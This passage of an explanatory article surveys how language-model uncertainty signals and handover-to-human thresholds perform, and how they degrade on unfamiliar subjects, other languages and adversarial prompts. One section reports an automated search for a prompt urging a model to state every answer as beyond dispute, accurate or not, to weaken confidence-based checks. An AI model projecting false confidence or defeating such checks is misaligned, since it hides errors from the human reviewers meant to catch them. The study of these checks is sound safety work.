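# How uncertainty signals in language models degrade under unfamiliar inputs, adversarial pressure and training

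## What is an uncertainty signal, and how does it trigger a handover to a human?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. The text can be fluent but wrong, and readers often cannot tell from the wording. An uncertainty signal is any score meant to measure how likely a particular answer or action is to be wrong. A handover trigger is a rule that passes control to a human or a simpler system when that score crosses a threshold.

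The idea of letting a program decline to make a prediction predates language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to 1970, when Chow and Hellman studied such programs. These systems have a predictor that produces an answer and a rejector that decides whether to release it or pass the case to a human expert. The rejector can release a wrong answer, which is a missed handover, or send a correct one to a human, which is a false alarm. Many rejectors use the predictor's confidence score, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that these rejectors are only as good as that score.

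For a program that sorts pictures into ten classes, the score is the probability of the top class. A language model has no single obvious score, because it writes sentences and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers have settled on four families of signal.

### Four families of signal

The uncertainty signal that takes the least computation comes from the token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. If the model gave its n chosen tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the whole answer is their product. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead, exp[(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ]. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty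 as one minus the geometric mean, which is 0.29 for this answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) still uses the simplest version, the probability of the chosen option on a multiple-choice question, as its main baseline.

One difficulty with token probabilities is getting access to them. Many companies sell their models through interfaces that hide the internals, and some of these interfaces return no usable probabilities. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement closed-box access. The other difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. A model that is sure the answer is Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital, Paris", which makes it look uncertain about the answer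 when it is not.

Measuring agreement across samples avoids both problems. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and checks how far the answers agree. On multiple-choice questions, the uncertainty of an answer is the share of the other samples that contradict it. For free text, the operator also needs a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats two answers as equivalent when each entails the other, groups equivalent answers into clusters, and computes the entropy (a standard measure of spread) over the clusters.

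One of the paper's example questions is "What is the target of the drug sotorasib?" The correct answer is a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Suppose the model gives ten answers, no two worded alike. Six name KRAS G12C, three name a different mutant, KRAS G12D, and one names another protein, EGFR. "It targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib inhibits the G12C form of KRAS" entail each other in the context of the question, so they belong to the same cluster. The three clusters contain 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers. Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p over the clusters, which gives 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30. A score based on exact wording would be 2.30 here, even though most of the answers agree.

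This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each cluster by the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. Both require ten generations per question, plus the comparisons between them. The score also depends on the clustering. For a question about the launch of a television service, the method separated answers that gave the full date from answers that gave only the year, so it reported uncertainty where there was arguably none. The score also reflects the question more than the particular answer. The six-three-one split yields 0.90 whether the system then returns G12C or EGFR.

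The most serious limit of repeated sampling is that it detects only errors that vary between samples. If all ten answers name the same wrong protein, semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude errors that a model learned consistently from bad data or faulty training.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer. In the numerical form, the model is prompted to give a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. In the linguistic form, a second model converts hedges in the answer, such as "probably" or "might", into a number. Both forms work on a closed-box model and need only one answer from it, although the linguistic form also requires a call to the second model. The model generates its stated confidence as text, and nothing in that process ensures that answers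 given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces while processing text. To build one, researchers record the activations as the model answers questions with known answers, then train the classifier to predict which of the model's answers are wrong. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, but running the probe afterwards takes almost no compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces the labels with semantic entropy, so the sampling happens once, during training, instead of at every question.

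A model's activations can hold information that its answers do not show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agree on a wrong result, while its activations lie near a direction associated with uncertainty. According to the paper, sampling requires computation on every question, while probing requires labels and training beforehand.

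| Family | What it measures | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the chosen words were | Output probabilities | None beyond the answer | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about meaning |
| Agreement across samples | How far repeated answers differ | Text only, for most versions | Several extra answers per question | Misses errors that repeat |
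| Verbal confidence | A stated number, or hedging in the text | Text only | A few tokens, or one call to a judging model | Nothing ties the statement to the success rate |
| Probe | A pattern in the activations that goes with errors | Model internals | Labels and training first, then very little | Learns from one set of examples |

### Calibration and ranking

A score can be good in two different senses. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. Abbasli and colleagues write the condition as Pr(correct | confidence = α) = α: of all answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

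ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 70% contributes a gap of 25 points. A perfect score is zero. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and researchers use different numbers of them.

The other sense is ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence level leaves AUROC unchanged.

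The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores 0.3² = 0.09 and a wrong one scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better.

An uncertainty signal can rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly yet be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated yet unable to rank them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Signal A assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Signal B assigns 80% to every answer.

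| | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A: 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 0.182 | 0.181 | 1.0 |
| Signal B: 80% always | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |

Signal A is badly overconfident, yet a threshold at 97% would stop every error and no correct answer. Signal B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check, and it still gets the better Brier score. A's fault is also easier to repair. With some labelled examples, an engineer can remove its calibration error by relabelling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%. Relabelling can't help B, because B gives right and wrong answers the same number. A single figure can therefore be misleading. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a fast confidence estimator for closed-box models, reports all three figures.

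### From a score to a handover

The system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to hand an answer to a human. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and its trigger catches 80% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. The trigger sends 160 wrong answers to a human and misses 40. It also sends 80 of the 800 correct answers, so the human has 240 answers to review, two-thirds of them wrong. The error rate among the 760 unreviewed answers is about 5%, compared with 20% for all 1,000. A threshold that sends more answers to a human would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

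The right threshold depends on the costs of errors and human review. If an answer has probability p of being right and an error costs L, releasing the answer costs (1 − p) × L on average. Sending it to a human costs c, so a handover has the lower average cost when p < 1 − c/L. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for any number of possible answers, with the cost of an error set to 1. The system abstains if the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example with c = 0.2, in which the system answers yes above 0.8, answers no below 0.2 and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the score has to be accurate only near the threshold.

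*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for an AI agent that either carries out a task or passes it to a person. If a review costs $5 and an error $100, the agent should act only when its confidence is at least 95%. This assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) subtracts the reviewer's error rate r, so the threshold becomes 1 − r − c/L. A reviewer who leaves 3% of cases wrong lowers it from 95% to 92%, and if the reviewer is careless or expensive enough, handover is pointless at any confidence. Costs and reviewers vary, so no single threshold suits every task. The same paper notes that a stricter threshold always lets fewer answers through but need not make them more accurate, since that depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

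Chow's rule treats the score as the true probability that an answer is correct. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%. Signal A never falls below 95%, so the system hands nothing over and all 20 errors go out, despite A's perfect ranking. Signal B is always 80%, so all 100 answers go to the human. That is the right decision given the information in B, but it saves no work. Ranking limits how well a trigger can perform, and calibration determines whether a threshold derived from costs comes close to that limit. *Act or Escalate?* proves a version of this, showing that expected cost grows with the size of the miscalibration.

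Builders of real triggers therefore correct the score before they apply the threshold. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses Chow's rule to withhold an agent's doubtful answers to questions about medical databases. It corrects the score first because the rule is optimal only with accurate probabilities. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) passes a question from a small model to a larger one and, if doubt remains, to a human expert. It fits its correction on just 100 examples.

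Any such correction relies on new questions resembling the examples it was based on. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to tune a signal and those it is applied to, such as new subject matter, a different style of question or a longer task. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases in a region where the predictor cannot recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Under a shift, an ambiguity score can stay low because the examples used to tune it included nothing like the new case.

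There is little published evidence on how often that happens. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 papers that propose uncertainty methods for language models. Nearly half of the methods that rely on labelled data were published without any test under distribution shift. Of the 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that these papers used most, 17 test question answering or commonsense reasoning. In one large collection of real chatbot conversations, factual questions made up 6.3% of queries.

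### How well the signals work under ordinary conditions

The broadest comparison on familiar ground is the one by Tao and colleagues. They tested 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. One prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and hedged wording where it was unsure. From that single response they read three signals: token probabilities, the stated number, and the hedging as a separate model judged it. A selection of their results:

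| Model | Accuracy | ECE: tokens / number / hedging | AUROC: tokens / number / hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.366 / 0.361 / 0.334 | 0.539 / 0.599 / 0.755 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – / 0.119 / 0.118 | – / 0.755 / 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 88.0% | 0.048 / 0.025 / 0.015 | 0.761 / 0.778 / 0.762 |
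| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.219 / 0.075 / 0.064 | 0.640 / 0.578 / 0.601 |

Averaged over all 80 models, hedging performed best on both measures, by roughly 10%, and Tao and colleagues recommend it. But their explanation of the small models' results weakens the case for it. Small models often failed to follow the instructions and gave garbled responses, which were usually wrong. The judge gave these responses low confidence, so it was partly detecting failure to follow the format. Among the models that answered at least three-quarters of the questions correctly, hedging had no advantage over the stated number, and both averaged an AUROC of about 0.745.

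As with signals A and B, good calibration did not guarantee good ranking. Across the models, the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and for hedging it was close to zero. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, was highly accurate and its stated confidence was off by only 7.5 points on average, but a trigger based on that confidence would separate its wrong answers from its right ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.578). AUROC was also more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology.

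Tao and colleagues' tables show that post-training, meaning all the training after a model first learns to predict text, had mixed effects in the Qwen3 family. In each of the six sizes tested both before and after post-training, the calibration of token probabilities got worse (at 4 billion parameters, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.418), while their ranking improved in five of the six. The effect is therefore less clear than the paper suggests when it concludes that post-training improved all three signals.

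The Qwen3 models were also tested on agreement across ten extra samples. On the largest, with 32 billion parameters, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, compared with best single-response figures of 0.705 and 0.149. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, agreement ranked errors no better than hedging did, so the extra computation helped mainly on the larger models.

Other comparisons also favour sampling. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests across 30 combinations of model and task with free-text answers, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two measures of agreement did best overall, though the ranking changed with the task. Probes do better when combined with sampling. Liang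 and colleagues trained classifiers on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using features of the sampled meanings alone and then adding token probabilities and activations. For one model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the additions raised AUROC from 0.922 to 0.965. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the gain was about 0.01 or less.

The figures for the 80 models call for some caution because they exclude, on average, 17% of responses, where the answer or the confidence could not be extracted. Some reasoning models also ran out of space before they finished, so their accuracy covers only the answers they completed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were multiple choice, whereas real users rarely provide a fixed list of options.

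Even at face value, these results fall well short of what the trigger in the 1,000-answer example needs. The estimates here assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Catching 80% of errors at a 10% false alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.93, but the highest that any of the 80 models reached from a single response was 0.809. With an AUROC of 0.75, typical of the stronger models, a trigger limited to 80 false alarms would catch about 74 of the 200 errors. Catching 160 would mean also sending about 360 correct answers to the human, who would then have to review more than half of all answers.

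## How much does a confidence score lose on unfamiliar questions, and why?

An uncertainty score has no fixed meaning until someone runs the model on questions with known answers and counts how often the answers with each score are wrong. Those error rates apply only to new questions that resemble the old ones. If the new questions are harder, more of the answers will be wrong. The scores may also stop tracking errors as they did before, for instance because the model has learned something false about the new subject and repeats it with confidence. These two problems have different effects and need different fixes.

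### When more of the answers are wrong

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If 9 of the 100 wrong answers and 9 of the 900 right ones get a particular confidence score, an answer with that score has a 50% chance of being wrong. On a harder subject, the model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong. If 9% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones still get that score, that makes 36 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so an answer with that score now has an 86% chance of being wrong.

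The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of error at a given score = (share of wrong answers with that score ÷ share of right answers with that score) × (number wrong ÷ number right)

In the example, the first factor is 9 both times, but the second rises sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3, so the odds of error rise from 1:1 to 6:1. The odds at every other score also rise sixfold. A score that corresponds to a 40% chance of error on the old questions corresponds to an 80% chance on the new ones, but a trigger with a 50% threshold set on the old questions would still release the answer.

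AUROC does not change, because it compares the scores of wrong answers with those of right ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The rates at which a fixed threshold catches errors and raises false alarms also stay the same. The trigger from the earlier example catches 80% of errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers, it releases 20 wrong answers and 810 right ones, so 2.4% of the released answers are wrong. With 400 errors, it releases 80 wrong answers and 540 right ones, so 12.9% are wrong.

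The operator can easily repair this kind of damage by checking a sample of answers to estimate the new error rate, then multiplying the odds by six. Statisticians call this case label shift, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they have developed corrections for it.

This kind of correction fails if the relationship between scores and errors has changed. If 9% of the right answers also received the score in the example, the first factor would be 1 and the score would carry no information. So when AUROC changes, or a threshold catches a different share of errors, something other than the error rate must have changed. Calibration error can rise whether the error rate or the relationship between scores and errors has changed.

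Research on this problem predates today's language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks on inputs that shifted progressively further from the training data, such as photographs with increasing blur. Uncertainty estimates got worse with every method. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one constant, worked on familiar data but failed under larger shifts. On advertising clicks, it did worse than no correction. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best.

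Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a small language model on questions about Wikipedia passages and then mixed in questions from other collections. Answers to which the model assigned a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. Overall accuracy was 81% on the familiar set and averaged 39% on the five others. By the formula above, that difference in accuracy alone would cut the 80% to about 37%, which is more than enough to explain the fall to 45%.

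### Thresholds carried from one subject to another

A more realistic test is to set a threshold on one collection of questions and apply it to another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 uncertainty methods and two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The questions were trivia, search-engine queries and school mathematics problems. Each threshold came from 500 questions and was tested on 1,000.

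Their measure is average recall error. Recall is the share of wrong answers that a threshold catches. For each target recall r* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they found a threshold that met the target on the first collection, applied it to the second and recorded the actual recall r. They then averaged the differences:

average recall error = average of |r* − r| over all targets

An error of 0.10 means that a trigger meant to catch 80% of wrong answers would typically catch about 70% or 90%. A method whose thresholds always caught everything or nothing would have an error of 0.5. Recall depends only on the scores of wrong answers, so a change in the share of answers that are wrong cannot affect it on its own. Any increase in the error beyond sampling noise therefore means that wrong answers score differently on the two collections.

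These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, tested on trivia:

| Signal | Threshold from trivia | Threshold from search questions | Threshold from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity (agreement across samples) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Degree matrix (agreement across samples) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| Token probabilities | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
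| The model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

For the true-or-false judgement, the prompt contains the question, several sampled answers and the model's final answer, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "true". This score did as well as semantic entropy when its threshold came from other trivia questions, but its error was seven times as large when the threshold came from mathematics. A trigger meant to catch 80% of errors might catch only 55%, or it might catch nearly all of them but also send many correct answers to the human.

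Verbal confidence missed its recall targets even without a shift to unfamiliar questions, probably because models state only a few distinct numbers, such as 90 or 95, so no threshold exists for most of those targets.

The methods ranked similarly when Bakman and colleagues applied thresholds set on trivia questions to mathematics. For Llama-3-8B, the error was 0.068 for semantic entropy, 0.216 for verbal confidence and 0.260 for the true-or-false judgement. Only four of the 19 methods stayed below 0.10 in every setting on both models: semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, a form of token probability that gives more weight to the words that answer the question. The degree matrix also uses agreement across samples but was not among the four, so using agreement does not guarantee that a method transfers well.

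Several methods lost less on GPT-4o-mini. When the threshold came from mathematics instead of trivia, semantic entropy's error on trivia fell from 0.060 to 0.045. But the error of LARS, a small network trained to score answers, rose from 0.048 to 0.289, even though its training data included all three collections. Both models date from 2024, and the differences between them make it risky to predict how much a newer model would lose.

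*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) supports the result for semantic measures. It fits a calibration correction on each of three datasets and reuses it on the other two. Semantic uncertainty gave the largest gains and varied least from model to model. In a few cases, a correction fitted on another dataset worked better than one fitted on the target dataset, because the model was only slightly miscalibrated on the target dataset and its examples provided little information for fitting a correction.

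### New tasks and new answer options

Some language models, which developers call decision models, return a probability for each option in a fixed list, such as the possible categories for a customer's message, and software acts on those probabilities directly. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied three small decision models, two of which appear in the table below. The familiar tasks covered news topics, the sentiment of film reviews, yes-or-no reading questions and school science. The nine shifted test sets introduced new subjects, changed how often each category was correct, added requests that fitted none of the categories, or altered the list of options.

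| Model | Accuracy: familiar / shifted | ECE: familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, as released | 73.3% / 57.5% | 0.178 / 0.289 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned and corrected | 78.5% / 64.2% | 0.018 / 0.087 |
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 91.1% / 80.4% | 0.084 / 0.182 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned and corrected | 91.4% / 80.1% | 0.038 / 0.078 |

The correction is temperature scaling, fitted on the familiar tasks. Under shift, fine-tuning alone cut the released 0.6B model's calibration error from 0.289 to 0.126, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 0.087, less than a third of the original. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, but the correction still helped, unlike in the advertising test by Ovadia and colleagues. The remaining error was nearly five times what the fine-tuned and corrected model had on familiar tasks.

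Results varied widely around the averages from one test set to another. As released, the small model sorted only 18% of bank customers' messages into the correct one of 77 categories, with a calibration error of 0.472. By contrast, changing how often each news category appeared did not reduce accuracy. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of the small model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so a trigger that accepted only those answers would still have let through many errors.

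Saeed and colleagues also chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among released answers below 10%. When the score was the probability of the top option, the small model's error rate exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests on shifted data. When the score also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, the error rate exceeded the limit in 5. They suggest the first score failed more often because one threshold on the top probability cannot suit tasks with very different numbers of options.

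In the same study, an input's distance from the familiar data was a poor basis for deciding whether to hand it over. Distance ranked errors at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.50 on the larger. Some unfamiliar tasks are easy, and some questions that look familiar are hard. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, the system withheld only about 40% of its answers.

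Correcting a confidence score can also make it worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method that learns from practice questions without known answers. The model answers each question twice, and the method records only whether the two answers agree. One record provides little information about a question, but hundreds of records show how often the model repeats answers with a given score. The method uses that rate as its confidence. After this practice, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

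The simpler version of the method corrects the token probabilities, while the fuller version trains a new score on the model's activations and corrects that. Zollo and colleagues tested both on up to nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the table, "same" means the practice questions came from the same collection as the test questions, and "other" means they came from a different one.

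| Signal | ECE, mathematics: same / other | ECE, question answering: same / other |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 / 0.101 | 0.293 / 0.290 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.135 / 0.135 | 0.401 / 0.398 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 / 0.140 | 0.094 / 0.180 |
| Score trained on activations, corrected | 0.046 / 0.095 | 0.119 / 0.157 |
| Agreement across 100 extra samples | 0.037 / 0.035 | 0.144 / 0.141 |

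Three of these signals use no practice questions, so their two figures hardly differ. The corrected token probabilities do well when the practice questions match the test. When the practice questions come from the other collection, their error on mathematics triples and they do worse than the uncorrected probabilities, but the correction still helps on question answering. The trained score loses less in both cases, though probes on activations also have trouble with new subjects.

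Agreement across 100 samples had the lowest error under shift but took 100 times as much compute. Its error was about four times as large on question answering as on mathematics, so the same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. This is presumably because models repeat the same wrong fact more often than the same wrong calculation.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Its training used mathematics problems, and its tests included science and trivia questions. Calibration error on the science and trivia questions was lower than with competing training methods, but the models' stated confidence still differed visibly from their accuracy.

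### Other languages

Translation can change the language of a question while keeping everything else the same. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 leading decision models the same items in English and 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8 points. A gap of this kind is almost unavoidable, because if right and wrong answers keep the same confidence scores and only the error rate changes, confidence can fall as far as accuracy only when every right answer scores 100% and every wrong one 0%.

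For each model, the threshold was set to the lowest value at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were right. The error rate among accepted answers therefore doubled, from 5% to 10%, even though the threshold accepted fewer answers in Tamil (80%) than in English (85%).

By a rough calculation, most of the loss in Tamil comes from the models' higher error rate. The models were about 89% accurate in English and 7.8 points less accurate in Tamil. In English, a threshold that accepts 85% of the answers, with 5% of those wrong, lets through about 91% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones. At the same two rates, it would accept 81% of the Tamil answers, and 9% of those would be wrong. The actual figures were 80% and 10%. The rest of the loss comes from poorer ranking of right answers above wrong ones, as AUROC fell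 from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil.

A stricter threshold can restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, but only 60% of the answers pass it. The loss also depends heavily on the underlying model. In Tamil, the eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 each lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The true losses are probably larger, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English items. Du and colleagues compared such translations with human translations of the same questions on two of the test collections, and the models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons.

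Training may be part of the cause. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on widely used languages can raise a model's confidence in languages with little training data, with almost no gain in accuracy there. Similarly, Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found that late in the training of GPT-2, an early language model, confidence rose as calibration got worse, especially on data unlike the training data.

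### Other wordings, and a prompt that urges confidence

Small changes in wording do much less damage. Bakman and colleagues added one or two typing errors to each question and, in a separate test, put three earlier questions and answers before each question. They measured how well each method ranked answers using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. Most methods' results barely changed, but a score based on the model's attention patterns (how strongly it links each token to the others) did worse when the earlier questions and answers were included.

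Prompts that urged confidence did more harm. The prompt for Llama-3-8B began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty." For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers ran an automated search over 15 rounds of rewriting and kept the prompt that most weakened three of the methods. That prompt told the model to present every answer as beyond dispute, accurate or not. Ranking got worse on several combinations of model and dataset, most of all for token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini, while methods based on agreement lost less. Only GPT-4o-mini's prompt came from a search for the most harmful wording, so the comparison does not show that it is the more fragile model.

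Confidence scores are also less reliable on long answers. Bakman and colleagues split biographies and other long texts into single claims and scored each one. The best approach was to write several questions about each claim, have the model answer them afresh and average the resulting scores. Even then, the methods were noticeably worse at ranking errors than they were on short trivia answers.

A confidence score may stay steady when the wording changes because it doesn't depend on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of scoring confidence on 11 models, using ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Confidence in an unchanged answer hardly moved. They then sampled ten answers to each question and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the rarest.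 On science questions, verbal confidence changed by only 0.03 more when the answer's meaning differed than when the same answer was reworded. This difference was 0.17 for token probabilities and 0.18 for the true-or-false judgement.

Standard tests can miss this fault. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer, and it still had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost no calibration error. Such a score could help a trigger find risky questions, but it couldn't be used to choose between two answers to the same question. The study leaves out methods based on agreement, but one of these, semantic entropy, has the same limit.

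### Whether ranking survives

Xia and colleagues also report results that separate calibration from ranking. They applied the same signals to SciQ, a set of science questions, and to PopQA, the factual questions mentioned earlier:

| Signal | ECE: SciQ / PopQA | AUROC: SciQ / PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| True-or-false judgement | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
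| Verbal confidence | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.66 |

Calibration was far worse on PopQA, yet all three signals ranked errors at least as well there. The main cause of the worse calibration must be a higher error rate, because if verbal confidence was on average 61 points too high, at most 39% of the answers can have been right. The pattern is similar but milder in the decision models. Du and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.867 across the 13 other languages, compared with 0.889 in English. On the shifted tasks in *SHIFT-JEV*, the main scores still reached 0.75 to 0.81.

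A confidence score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones can also fall to about chance. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that searches medical documents when the model is unsure. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen2.5-32B was right 72% of the time, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions with ten options, it was right 15% of the time and the AUROC was 0.506. The best of five attempts to correct the signal raised the AUROC to 0.507.

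On 200 of the specialist questions, verbal confidence and three measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs of about 0.39, so wrong answers tended to get more confidence than right ones. Agreement across five samples reached only 0.522, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A set of 200 questions contains only about 30 right answers, so the difference between 0.39 and chance is uncertain. None of the five signals would have been useful for a trigger.

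Luck may explain much of this. Guessing among ten options gives 10% accuracy. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, 15% accuracy would mean it knew about 5% of the answers and got roughly two-thirds of its right answers by luck. No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

Luck cannot fully explain the loss, because stronger models showed it too. She and colleagues repeated the test with verbal confidence on five newer models. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly, yet its AUROC fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614 on these questions. GLM-5.1's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.538 and MiniMax-M2.5's from 0.815 to 0.532. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were already close to chance on the exam. The exam figures are imprecise because each model made only 8 to 26 errors in 200 answers.

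Across the studies, calibration usually suffers when the subject, task or language changes. Results for ranking are mixed, and they suggest that the loss depends on how far the questions go beyond what the model knows. Agreement across samples held up best in the tests by Bakman and colleagues and by Zollo and colleagues, and verbal confidence did worst or nearly worst in both. These comparisons used mostly small models, and the newest models in the medical study were tested only on verbal confidence.

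On the specialist questions, where agreement also failed, the error rate is a better guide and takes little work to estimate. A reviewer who checked 50 of those answers would find about 43 wrong, which is reason enough to hand over all such questions, whatever their scores.

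## Do detectors that read a model's internal state work on new domains?

Token probabilities and agreement across samples need labelled examples only to set a threshold. A probe also needs them to learn what a model's activations look like when an answer is wrong, so on a new domain both the threshold and the learned pattern can fail.

### How a probe can learn the wrong thing

Most probes use the activations at one layer, often those for the last token of the answer. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per answer, called h here. A linear probe computes

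probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

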